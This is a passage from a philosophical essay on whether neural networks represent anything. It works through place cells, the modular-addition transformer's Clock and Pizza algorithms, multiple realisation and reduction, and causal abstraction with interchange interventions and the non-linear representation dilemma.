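His own description of the place-cell case counts against them. He calls theories on which the cells represent features of the environment undeniably successful at prediction, explanation and intervention, and he says that all three readings fit the results. The sides couldn't agree on that success if each had its own standard for it. When Muller and Kubie moved the card and the place fields moved with it, everyone could see that the intervention had worked, whatever they thought the cells represented. They disagree about what that success is evidence for. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that several interpretations fit the same data. It is a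 real problem, but the sides still have common data to interpret.

Scientists can also start with very modest commitments. To study sleep, they must be able to recognise a sleeping animal, but they don't need a view about what sleep ultimately is. Hochstein grants that experiments may change these starting ideas, and if they can, they also constrain them. The same applies to the ontological naturalist's list of examples. People picked out gold by its colour long before chemists could say what gold was, and they included pyrite. Chemists started from that list and later removed pyrite. A theory of content could likewise begin with place cells, plants and thermostats and end by excluding some of them.

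The three readings also don't agree about every possible experiment. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto say that, for rats to plan with their place cells, another part of the brain would have to compare the sequences and choose between them. Evidence of this would make the case against map use much weaker, though the argument that similarity isn't content would stand. Hochstein also goes too far when he says that Egan's view would leave no experiments to do on what the cells represent and how they come to represent it. The ecological component of her account requires nearly all of those experiments, under a different description.

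Hochstein has a good point about the remaining dispute, between Bechtel and Egan. Even if we knew every correlation between the cells and the surroundings, and everything the rest of the brain did with the cells' output, Bechtel would say we had found the content, and Egan would say we had everything we needed to choose a gloss. More recordings would not settle the dispute. Nor would pointing out that neuroscientists posit representations, because Bechtel and Egan disagree about what neuroscientists are positing. A methodological naturalist who holds that representation is real because neuroscience needs it still has to say whether neuroscience needs content, or only reliable correlations that other parts of the brain use.

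## A modular-addition network whose mechanism is known

Researchers have worked out how most of the computation runs in a few small artificial networks, which they have not done for a rat's brain. The best-studied of these networks does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Once we can describe each step of its computation, we can ask what a word like "represents" adds to the explanation.

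The task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count restarts after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means the count restarts at 113. The sum of 50 and 80 is 130, so the correct output is 130 − 113 = 17.

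### How the network adds

The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a one in that number's slot. Its first matrix, the embedding, turns this list into 128 activations. Nanda and colleagues found that these activations are mostly mixtures of sines and cosines of the number at a few frequencies. At frequency *k*, the number *a* lands *ak*/113 of a full turn around a circle. The trained network uses five frequencies: *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

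For *k* = 14, the number 50 lands after 700/113 turns, or six full turns plus about 70 degrees. The number 80 lands at about 328 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80.

Next, the network combines the two inputs. An attention layer brings information about both to one place, and a layer of 512 neurons (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes the result. Together they compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry:

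cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For our sum, the cosine is about 0.79 and the sine is about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38 degrees, which equals 70 + 328 − 360 and is the angle that represents 17 at this frequency.

In the last step, the network gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the summed angle. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, and wrong answers score less, sometimes only slightly. At *k* = 14, the angle for 25 is 3 degrees from the angle for 17, so 25 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies, which widens the gap. With equal weights, which only roughly match the real network's, 17 scores 5 because all five waves peak there, an effect physicists call constructive interference. The scores for 25 are 1.00, −0.99, 0.82,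 0.99 and −0.42, a total of 1.40, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

### The evidence in 2023 and the gap it left

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but did badly on the others until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and it suggests that training eventually replaced memorised answers with a method of adding.

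The first clue to how the network adds was that its activations repeated at regular intervals as the inputs changed. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of each neuron's variation. The map from the neurons to the output scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

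Nanda and colleagues then removed individual frequencies from the output scores. Removing any of the five made the network's errors much worse, and removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the neurons' activity along the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

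They wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they had shown what the MLP produces but not how its neurons produce it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, addressed this for a simpler two-layer network that adds modulo 23. Each neuron responds to one frequency and gives a noisy, biased signal. Neurons that share a frequency have phases (the starting points of their waves) spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

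### What "encodes the angle" adds

Representational words are common in descriptions of this network. Nanda and colleagues write that certain directions "represent" the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and that the output matrix "reads off" these values. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as "representing numbers as rotations". We can restate these descriptions without such words. For each input *a*, certain combinations of activations are close to the cosine and sine of *a*'s angle, and later matrices multiply and add them. We would expect the same results from every ablation under either description.

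Saying that the embedding "encodes the angle" also confuses vehicle with content. The angle is a property of the activations, so it belongs to the vehicle. There is no angle outside the network for the activations to represent. If they have content, it is presumably the number.

But it is hard to say which number. The network never receives the number 50, only a one in a certain slot. Suppose we double every label modulo 113, so that the slot for 50 becomes the slot for 100, the slot for 80 becomes 47, and the slot for 17 becomes 34. With the same weights, the network still adds correctly, since 100 + 47 = 147 and 147 − 113 = 34. Multiplying the labels by any number from 3 to 112 works equally well. The frequencies also depend on the labels, so doubling changes *k* = 14 to *k* = 7.

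*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Previous analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies in such networks, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The mixture came from putting the numbers in the wrong order. If we replace each non-zero number with its discrete logarithm (the power to which we must raise a fixed base to get that number), only a few frequencies remain. Multiplying numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms, so this network also reduces its task to addition.

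These results favour Egan's view that mathematical contents are a compact way to describe how a device's states cause one another. A reductionist might reply that every acceptable labelling has the same circular structure, and that the content is a position in that structure. This is plausible, but a reductionist who says this can no longer claim that the activations are about 50 and not 100. The training history doesn't support that claim either, because the training examples consisted of the same unlabelled slots, and only the researchers' intentions connect a slot with the number 50.

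The network is also an unusually easy case for deflationists, because it has no environment. By contrast, a place cell's firing varies with the rat's location, and the rat can run the wrong way. Theories that base content on such relations barely apply to this network, but may apply better to networks trained on photographs or text.

### Whether a list of weights would explain as much

The network has about 226,000 weights. Given the full list and enough time, anyone could calculate its output for every pair of inputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) deny that this would amount to understanding. They write that we understand each individual part of a neural network but not the system, and they call networks an exemplar of "the pitfalls of reductionism".

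Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of analysis. We can ask what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, or how a physical device carries out the algorithm. They think we already know nearly everything about a network at the third level, and they want explanations at the other two.

They also connect explanation with compression. A pendulum's positions over time would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting point are enough to reproduce them. A good explanation uses regularities in this way, but people must also be able to understand it, since compressing a computer file makes it shorter but no clearer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* similarly criticizes researchers who had described a network's MLP by running through every possible input, because their description was as large as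 what it described and so compressed nothing.

By this standard, five frequencies and two identities explain far more than 226,000 numbers. Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues discover when the adding mechanism formed. They measured how the network performed at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and without them. They found that the mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs remained poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone with only the weights from each stage would have had all the data needed for this finding, but no reason to do that calculation.

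This is a good argument for abstraction, but I doubt it counts against reductionism. The account in terms of sines and cosines is a lower-level account of how the network adds, and it leaves out most of the weights because they don't matter individually. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the low-level facts determine everything about the network. They also assume that the right abstractions will be computations over representations, where a representation must correspond to features of the input and so of the outside world. In this network, the geometry of the activations already provides the compression, whether or not the activations are about anything.

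### The Clock and the Pizza

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. This matters whenever two networks could get the same answers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported such networks for modular addition.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, in which the inputs affect how much weight each position gets. Others had constant attention, which adds the inputs together. The two networks they compared most closely, one of each kind, both placed the numbers on circles. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, and named it the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying one input by the other, which is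 difficult with constant attention. The network with constant attention used a method they named the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from which pair of opposite slices of the circle contains the midpoint. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

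This weakness appears in the scores. With *w* = 2π*k*/59, the two algorithms score a possible answer *c* as follows:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, against about 75 percent for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. Circles with different frequencies have different near-opposite pairs, so one circle can compensate for another's errors. The ordinary-attention network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

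When the researchers increased the strength of attention from zero, trained networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. The networks were also more varied than these two categories. Some may have combined the algorithms, and only about a third of the one-layer networks met the researchers' criterion for having circles at all.

### Pegs, money and multiple realisation

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used cases like this in the 1970s to defend higher-level explanations. Putnam imagined a board with a square hole an inch high and a round hole an inch across, and a cubical peg slightly less than an inch high. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could deduce this from the positions of all the particles and the forces between them. Putnam thought a much better explanation was that the peg and board are rigid and the peg is too wide at its corners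 for the round hole. That explanation works equally well for wood and steel, even though their particles differ.

Fodor's example was monetary exchange. Economists have generalisations about it, but people can pay with shells, banknotes or a signature on a cheque. A physical description of everything used as payment would be a long list of unrelated items, and physicists would have no use for such a category. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have laws of their own even though every event they describe is physical.

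On this argument, a higher-level term is justified if it covers cases that differ in mechanism. The addition networks show that this isn't quite enough. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network gave correct sums for the training pairs from memory. The description "gives the correct sum for these pairs" covers both that network and the finished one, but we can't use it to predict how either will do on other pairs. Fodor also required higher-level terms to appear in generalisations that hold for new cases.

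"Places the numbers on circles" meets that requirement better. It leads us to expect that activations in both Clock and Pizza networks will repeat at regular intervals, and that removing an important frequency will hurt performance. "Adds the angles" applies to fewer networks, but it also leads us to expect that opposite inputs will cause them no special difficulty. Both descriptions are useful, and which we want depends on what we are trying to explain.

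However, both are about the shape of the activations. Putnam's "rigid" is also a higher-level term, but nobody thinks that a rigid peg represents anything. Multiple realisation is a good reason to keep abstract terms, but the claim "this activation represents 50" needs a further argument about what describing the activations as numbers adds to describing them as circles.

### Reducing case by case

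The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed one reductionist response, which is to reduce a higher-level term separately for each kind of system. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and geologists study each separately without looking for laws about jade. We could similarly say that addition is the Clock mechanism in one network and the Pizza mechanism in the other. This leaves out nothing about either network, but alone it doesn't explain why such different mechanisms both begin with numbers on circles.

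Alternatively, reductionists can look for structure that the mechanisms share. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim to have found it in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

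The theorem doesn't directly apply to 59 or 113, which are prime and so don't split into smaller factors. But a neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers near one another on its circle, so its activity narrows down the possible answers roughly as a remainder does. A few frequencies together identify one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this pattern. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of sine waves and still get perfect accuracy. Transformers with several layers also needed terms that depend on the two inputs jointly.

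McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm because it leaves the details open. For example, a program can search a road network by always exploring the nearest junctions first, whatever format it uses to store its list of junctions. They count Clock and Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, who were interested in the details that the algorithm omits. The algorithm is also looser than the one McCracken and colleagues expected to find. They first hypothesized that networks would use the exact theorem where the modulus has factors, and widened the hypothesis after seeing networks learn frequencies that didn't fit. Agreement with the wider version is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

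### One mechanism after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that Clock and Pizza networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They examined the signals entering the MLP's neurons in Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks. In both networks, the signals for each frequency formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern for both kinds of attention. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, "does not occur naturally in practice".

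If they are right, the best-known example of multiple realisation in interpretability was largely a mistake, and we should revise the account of how Nanda and colleagues' network combines its inputs, though the circles at the start and the cosine scores at the end would remain. But all five people who wrote the first of these 2025 papers also worked on the second, so the second isn't an independent check. Zhong and colleagues also based their distinction partly on the final scores, and two networks can have similar signals at one stage and still differ later. Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on which stages and details have to match, which formal mappings between levels are meant to make precise.

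Some variety remains even on the new account. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave an MLP its two inputs side by side instead of adding them first, the signals formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They treat the torus as part of the same family as the disc, since flattening it in a certain way produces the disc. A reductionist can say that they found a shared lower-level structure, while a follower of Fodor can say that this structure is itself a higher-level property, because it is multiply realised by countless different sets of weights. I think both are right. Researchers arrived at the general account without deciding whether any activation is about a number.

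### Whether mechanists are reductionists

Williams and colleagues dismissed the charge that interpretability is reductionist, but Molina Marchese (2026) argues in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that philosophers of mechanism are reductionists after all.

Molina Marchese thinks mechanists are committed to identifying higher-level kinds with types of mechanism, and so to reducing mental states to brain states, because they explain systems by taking them apart and finding types of component that recur from case to case. He notes that multiple realisation is the traditional obstacle to such identities. He agrees that the mechanists' view looks non-reductive at first. A whole affects what its parts do, as a rolling wheel carries its atoms along, and this might suggest that the whole can't be reduced to its parts.

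He is right that mechanists need types. An explanation of one network would be of little use if nothing in it recurred elsewhere, and the 2025 papers depend on a recurring type, the neuron whose input is a simple sum of waves. But we can recognise a type of part without identifying the whole activity with one type of mechanism. The same type of neuron appears in networks with a disc and in networks with a torus, and a child with a pencil can add modulo 59 without using sine waves. So even if every network trained on this task shared one mechanism, that would at most justify identifying the mechanism with addition as these networks do it, which is the case-by-case reduction that Kim recommends.

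## Causal abstraction as a definition of representation

The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simple model, such as an algorithm with a few steps, is a faithful simplification of a complicated one, such as a neural network. It is meant to give exact answers to questions such as whether the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and describes the main difficulty as finding an account that is simpler than the full list of weights but still true of the network.

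In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to define when a system carries out a computation, and then ask what the word "represents" adds. Their definition uses only variables, functions and changes to them. If the definition succeeds, anyone who wants to reduce representational words to mechanism has at least the first half of a reduction.

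### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that calculates its value from the values of certain others. Researchers call these functions mechanisms, a word that means much more in philosophy of science. If no variable depends on itself, we can start from the inputs and calculate everything else in turn. Geiger, Harding and Icard write Run(*M*) for the complete list of resulting values. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and an algorithm is one whose variables are its intermediate results.

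Their main example is a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. It uses XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One gate compares *A*₁ with *A*₂ and outputs *B*₁, another compares *A*₃ with *A*₄ and outputs *B*₂, and a third compares *B*₁ with *B*₂ and outputs *C*. So *C* is 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists have used this task since the 1980s to test abstract thinking, with pairs of shapes or pictures instead of numbers. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

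We intervene on a variable by replacing its function with a fixed value and letting the rest of the model run. In an interchange intervention, we take that value from a run on one input, the source, and insert it during a run on another, the base. This is the patching described earlier, except that we also make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The theory turns this comparison into a definition. Suppose *L* is the network and *H* the algorithm. One map, τ, translates complete states of *L* into complete states of *H*. Another, ω, translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The pair of maps is an exact transformation if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

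τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two routes must always end in the same state. The maps must also reach every state and every intervention in the algorithm's sets, so that every working part of the algorithm corresponds to something in the network.

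In the simplest kind of exact transformation, called a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of variables in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that we can always build one by ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and then treating some values of each group as equivalent.

### A network that compares pairs

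Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that does the same task as the circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, multiplied by its weights, and then applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Call the inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, the first hidden layer *h*₁ to *h*₄ and the second *k*₁ to *k*₄. Before ReLU, the sums are:

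- First hidden layer: *x*₁ − *x*₂ for *h*₁, *x*₂ − *x*₁ for *h*₂, *x*₃ − *x*₄ for *h*₃, and *x*₄ − *x*₃ for *h*₄
- Second hidden layer: (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄) for *k*₁, (*h*₃ + *h*₄) − (*h*₁ + *h*₂) for *k*₂, *h*₁ + *h*₂ for *k*₃, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ for *k*₄
- Output: *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the sums in the first hidden layer are (1, −1, 1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 1, 0). The sums in the second layer are (0, 0, 1, 1), which ReLU does not change. The last sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so the network outputs 0.

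The map from the network to the circuit sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first two units of the first hidden layer have equal activations, and to 0 if they differ. It sets *B*₂ in the same way from the other two units. It sets *C* to 1 if the network's output is zero or less, and to 0 if it is positive. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. On our input, the map gives *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 1, and the circuit gives the same values, since neither pair matches.

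Next, we intervene on the first hidden pair while the network processes (1, 0, 1, 0). We set the pair to (0, 0), its value whenever the first two inputs are equal. The first hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is positive, so the map gives *C* = 0. In the circuit, we set *B*₁ to 1 and leave *B*₂ at 0. These differ, so the circuit also outputs 0.

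The formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network explains why this works. If the inputs are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the sum before the final ReLU is

| |*a* − *b*| − |*c* − *d*| | − 0.99|*a* − *b*| − 0.99|*c* − *d*|

This is 0 if both pairs match, −1.98 if neither does, and 0.01 if exactly one does. The last two weights must be negative. If they were positive, the network would output 1.98 on our first input, and the map would give the wrong answer. The weights must also be slightly smaller than 1 in size, or the output would be 0 in every case.

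One successful swap is weak evidence that the algorithm fits. In the larger version, each of the four inputs is one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible combinations of inputs. There are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that confirms the match. When a network matches an algorithm imperfectly, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that researchers studying large language models usually aim only for an approximate match.

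### Does *B*₁ cause anything?

Each value of *B*₁ is just a set of possible activations, so one might suspect that the activations do all the causing. Jaegwon Kim, who recommended reducing higher-level terms case by case, is also known for an argument that supports this suspicion, called the exclusion argument. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If a higher-level property is distinct from that physical cause, it can only be a second, redundant cause of the same event. It is hard to believe that all higher-level causes are redundant in this way, so a higher-level property that doesn't reduce to something physical causes nothing. Applied to a network, the argument implies that the higher-level variable causes nothing if the vehicle does all the causing.

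Interventionists, such as the philosopher James Woodward, reply that a cause is something we could change to change the effect. On this view, a more detailed description isn't always better. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The cause that matches the effect is the target's redness.

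The little network behaves the same way. On our input, the first hidden pair was (1, 0). If we change it to (0, 1), the second layer is still (0, 0, 1, 1) and the output is still 0. If we change it to (0, 0), the output changes. So the output depends on whether the two activations are equal, which is what *B*₁ records.

A defender of Kim can object that we never changed *B*₁ by itself, since we could only change it by changing activations. That is true, but the objection would be fair only if *B*₁ and the activations could vary independently. We can find out which of two drugs cures a headache by giving one without the other, but we can't vary *B*₁ while holding fixed the activations that make it up, so our failure to do so is no evidence that *B*₁ has no effect. The objection is stronger where causal abstraction fails. If two ways of setting *B*₁ to 1 led to different outputs, setting *B*₁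 to 1 would have no single effect, and we would have to explain the outputs in terms of the activations.

This reply does not require *B*₁ to be irreducible. The map specifies exactly which activations make up each of its values, and Kim allows reduced properties to be causes. The interventionist and the reductionist can both accept *B*₁, though for different reasons. They can accept this variable without deciding whether it is about anything.

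### What representation adds

In this example, *B*₂ could represent whether two faces have the same expression, if each of the last two inputs is 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Geiger, Harding and Icard take three conditions for representation from earlier work by Harding. The vehicle must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent the property. *B*₂ meets all three. It normally correlates perfectly with whether the expressions match, and the circuit needs it to get the right answer. It can also misrepresent whether they match, because if we force *B*₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling, the circuit treats the expressions as different and gives the wrong output.

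They suggest that the network's vehicles inherit these contents from the algorithm. The second pair of hidden units together represents sameness of expression because it does in the network what *B*₂ does in the circuit. This is a version of functionalism, the view that a state has its content because of its causal role.

The definition reduces content only in part, because Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and set aside how they got them. If we connected the same network to pictures of arrows, the hidden pair would stand for sameness of direction instead. The network's structure can still account for the relation of sameness, though not for what stands in that relation. In the modular-addition network, we could relabel the inputs so that the activations for 50 became the activations for 100. But if we swap "smile" and "frown" at both inputs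 here, the hidden pair will still track whether they are the same.

The exclusion argument therefore arises again for content. Replacing the faces with arrows changes what *B*₂ is about, but if the input numbers stay the same, so does every later activation. The interventionist reply showed that *B*₂ makes a difference to the output, but not that its being about faces does. A defender of content would have to say that content explains something else, such as why the output is a correct answer about the faces.

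Misrepresentation is harder to account for. Suppose a trained network matches the circuit almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally enters for matching faces, and it outputs the wrong answer. We would like to say that the network misrepresented those faces as the same. However, we could write a second algorithm with a variable just like *B*₂ except that it treats that pair as a match. This algorithm fits the network exactly and contains no mistake. On the strict definition, the network implements the second algorithm, not the first.

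This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, with faces in place of dogs and horses. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one. One possible reason they give is that the less accurate algorithm is simpler, and simpler algorithms may give better predictions. Another is that the network may belong to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason is more useful to a reductionist, because correction is a causal process that doesn't depend on what investigators find convenient, but it doesn't apply to a trained network that nobody is correcting.

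### Translating before grouping

In the hand-built network, separate neurons correspond to separate variables, but training rarely produces this arrangement. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they could not match the circuit's variables to groups of neurons. After rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, they could match each variable to some of the new axes. The rotation is reversible, so it loses no information.

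Geiger, Harding and Icard call any reversible change of variables a translation. In their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which translations are allowed.

They show the danger with another circuit. One part, *D*₁, compares the first two inputs, as *B*₁ did, but nothing uses the result. A second part, *D*₂, works out the whole answer from all four inputs at once and passes it to the output. This circuit never compares the second pair separately, but we can still calculate whether that pair matches, because *B*₂ equals the XNOR of *D*₁ and *D*₂. So this circuit implements the original one under some translation.

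This translation requires odd interventions. To imitate setting *B*₁ to 1, we have to set *D*₁ to 1 and also rewire *D*₂ to compare only the last two inputs. Anyone who thinks this isn't really the same algorithm needs a reason to reject the translation.

### Why unrestricted mappings are trivial

Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar difficulty about computation. They argued that if computing means only going through states that map onto a program's states, nearly everything computes nearly everything. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states, and we can pair the first with a program's first step, the second with its second step, and so on. David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also have parts that correspond to the program's parts and depend on one another in the right ways. Causal abstraction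 imposes this kind of requirement.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the requirement is too weak if we may use any translation. Their theorem covers a network and an algorithm for the same task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts and digital images.
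- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some activations would make the rest of the network produce that output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

When these conditions hold, some translation makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention, including nested ones. The theorem therefore implies that the network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network and is small enough to fit in it. It does not imply that a network that adds numbers also plays chess, because a chess algorithm gives different answers.

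The proof constructs the translation one layer at a time. Because each input produces distinct activations, the translation can encode all of them in each new coordinate, and we can read off the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs and form a combination that the network may never produce without a swap. The translation can send this combination back to any unused point in the layer, so the proof chooses one from which the network will give the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused points, because uncountably many points lead to each output and the swaps need only countably many.

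In effect, the translation carries out the algorithm and uses the network to output the answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular cases without finding a pattern that extends to new ones.

### What happens when researchers train the mappings

A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some. They trained a small network to compare pairs, using lists of four numbers in place of shapes, until it was more than 99 percent accurate. Then they tested it against three algorithms: one that works out both comparisons before combining them, one that works out only the first comparison before calculating the answer, and one that copies the first input and then calculates the answer in a single step. For each algorithm, they used three kinds of mapping. The simplest used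 the neurons as they were, the next allowed a linear change of axes, and the most flexible was a neural network whose operation could be reversed.

With linear mappings, the first two algorithms matched much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores the results of its comparisons. With the flexible mapping, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and this apparent finding disappeared. When Sutter and colleagues applied the most flexible mappings to an untrained network with random weights, they still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 percent for the algorithm with both comparisons.

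The third algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every mapping tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the required interventions are strikingly hard to find, even with a reversible neural network as the mapping. That is accurate for the third algorithm but not for the other two. Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have succeeded for the third as well, since the activations seem to contain the necessary information.

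They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second clause begins with the first name or the second. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet the flexible mapping matched the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100 percent on models with random weights.

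The theorem doesn't predict this, because a model with random weights can't do the task. A random network can score 100 percent partly because the score is computed on a sample of interchange interventions, which can miss the ones the network fails. There must be some that it fails. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so interchange intervention accuracy on such swaps is the same as ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note. On the strict definition, then, a random network does not implement the algorithm under any mapping. The problem remains for networks that succeed at their task, and those are the networks whose algorithms we most want to know.

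### Restricting the mappings

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers usually assume that networks encode it linearly, along directions, and allow only linear mappings.

Their own results give it some support. The largest Pythia model started to learn the names task after about 3,000 steps of training. A flexible mapping with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly before and throughout training, while the linear mapping improved roughly as the model did. They find this suggestive but admit they can't turn it into an argument. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have been doing some of the task too.

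Not all information in neural networks is encoded linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, and treat each choice of variables as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

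Another option is to penalise complicated mappings. Researchers who use probes faced this problem earlier, because a powerful probe can learn to calculate a property that the network never calculates. They suggested measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how long a description it needs. But they did not settle how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues think the same question is open for causal abstraction.

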